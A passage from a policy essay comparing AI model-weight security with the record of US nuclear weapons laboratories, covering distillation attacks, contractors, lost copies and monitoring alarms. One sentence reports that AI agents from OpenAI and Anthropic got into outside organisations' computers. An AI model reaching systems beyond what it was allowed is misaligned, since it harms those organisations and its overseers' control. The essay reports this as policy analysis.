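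An AI model in use is harder to protect than a classified document, so in this respect the weapons laboratories' record understates the difficulty a government AI laboratory would face. A document can stay in a vault until someone needs it, but a model in use has to be in the memory of working computers. Venado alone has 2,560 of the chips that combine an ordinary processor with one suited to AI. A laboratory developing a leading model would have to protect far more machines, together with the software that connects them.

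A government AI laboratory's hardware may be insecure. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the firm Gladstone AI, warned that a national project using existing suppliers could end up with data centres that give China hidden access. Replacing those suppliers would take years, and a change of owner would leave the same chips and cables in place.

#### Customers

Unlike the weapons laboratories, which do not sell the public answers based on warhead designs, AI companies sell access to their models. A rival can use that access for distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of creating more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using them for over 16 million exchanges with its models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing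 their data*. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that many of the accounts might have looked ordinary.

By September, three US security agencies were warning that six China-based firms had used large-scale distillation to extract abilities from models by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Distillation does not require stealing a model's weights, so locked racks and guards would not have stopped it.

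The nuclear record greatly understates the security risk for any AI laboratory with customers. A government laboratory could avoid the added risk by having no customers, but it would lose the income, and people outside would lose access to its best models, which was one of Forethought's objections to a single project. If it sold access, it would face the same attacks as a company.

#### Speed and contractors

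Some of the documents that Quintana took home were decades old and still secret. An AI laboratory would not have to keep most model weights secret for as long, because a model loses its lead much sooner. In that respect, the weapons laboratories' record is too pessimistic a guide to how well an AI laboratory could protect its secrets.

But rapid change also makes rules go out of date, as DOE's 1999 controls did. The 2007 compliance order gave Los Alamos almost 17 months to renew approval for every classified computer system. Engineers at an AI laboratory might replace much of the software in that time. They would have to wait for approval or work on unapproved systems, and they would face that choice more often than the nuclear record suggests.

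The use of contractors is the closest match between the nuclear weapons laboratories and a government AI project. Aschenbrenner expected companies to take part in such a project, and Los Alamos National Laboratory says its work on advanced AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence", will depend on close partnerships. A government project would therefore probably pay companies to do secret work under federal supervision, as DOE does.

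If anything, that arrangement would work worse in AI than it has at the weapons laboratories. DOE has had decades to learn about nuclear security, yet in 2012 it still relied on contractors to check a test for their own guards. Most AI expertise is in the companies that federal officials would be checking. Aschenbrenner, however, wanted intelligence agencies to run security themselves. DOE's record is weaker evidence against that plan, because DOE left daily security to its contractors.

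### The three cases in an AI laboratory

Like the hard drives that went missing in 2000, a portable copy of a model's weights is a compilation, because it puts the results of years of research into one file. The briefcases that arrived at Los Alamos in 2025 contained such copies. The drives disappeared after they were back in a vault, so a laboratory would need controls on stored copies as well as armed security in transit. It would have to record who had each copy, keep the key that unlocks it separately, and destroy copies that nobody needed.

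A joint project would also have to decide who was responsible if a copy went missing. DOE and Los Alamos had not settled that question in 2000. If a company's file were kept in a government vault, the company and the government would each have even more reason to assume the other was in charge.

In an AI laboratory, the equivalent of Quintana's open port could be a USB port on a machine that holds model weights, but it would more likely be an unrestricted internet connection or a storage account that every engineer can read. Specialists at Los Alamos already knew about the open ports, so warning the staff would not be enough. An AI laboratory would need someone with the authority and the duty to close every such route. That person would have to check again whenever engineers added machines, and sometimes delay an experiment.

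An operator's assurance that all its monitoring systems work would be like Y-12's favourable reports about itself. If a laboratory had an alarm for unusually large transfers, it might go off several times a day, because researchers move huge files for good reasons. The people on duty would learn to ignore it, as the guards did at Y-12, and a report that the alarm was working would be true but nearly useless. A better test would be to have outsiders try to remove a harmless file the size of the model weights and see whether anyone stopped them.

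This problem would remain if the government left the models with private companies and only set security standards. Officials would still have to find out whether the companies met those standards, and the companies' own reports would be the cheapest source of that information.

### Would private companies do better?

The lapses at the weapons laboratories and Y-12 show that government-owned sites can fail badly, but not that they fail more often than private companies would with equally valuable secrets. Aschenbrenner could accept the findings of every Los Alamos audit and still argue that an AI company would have done worse.

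Public information about the companies gives him some support. Wentz wrote that OpenAI had reported breaches of its internal systems by intruders who wanted details of its model designs. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* says Gladstone found weaknesses at every stage of model development and concluded that attacks costing less than $20,000 could paralyse a data centre. Gladstone thought Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, including model weights, but the article's summary cites no proven theft.

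*AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* puts most AI laboratories at level 2 or 3 on a five-level security scale and says level 5 is needed to protect against the most capable states. The summary is undated, so security may have improved since it was written. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their own AI agents had got into outside organisations' computers, but those were failures to contain a model, not thefts of one.

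This evidence is hard to compare with the nuclear record. Government auditors have published decades of findings on the weapons laboratories, and Los Alamos would look much better if its own announcements were the only source. AI companies have had much more freedom to decide what the public learns about their security, so a company with few known lapses might be secure, or it might have missed or concealed others.

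Contractors run the weapons laboratories from day to day, so the laboratories are not a pure example of government control. Critics can blame either DOE or the contractors for the failures, depending on whether they distrust government or private companies. The lapses are only indirect evidence about how an AI laboratory staffed entirely by federal employees would perform.

DOE may also be unusually badly run for a government agency. The Rudman panel thought so, and cited the National Reconnaissance Office, the spy satellite agency, as a better model. If the panel was right, a better-run agency could do better than DOE's record suggests. But the panel based its case on how the office organised its work. It did not show that the office lost fewer secrets, which would have required a count of losses at both agencies, and the office has good reasons to keep such a count secret.

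Intelligence agencies have also had serious security failures. In 2013 Edward Snowden, who worked for a contractor at the National Security Agency, copied many of its classified documents and gave them to journalists.
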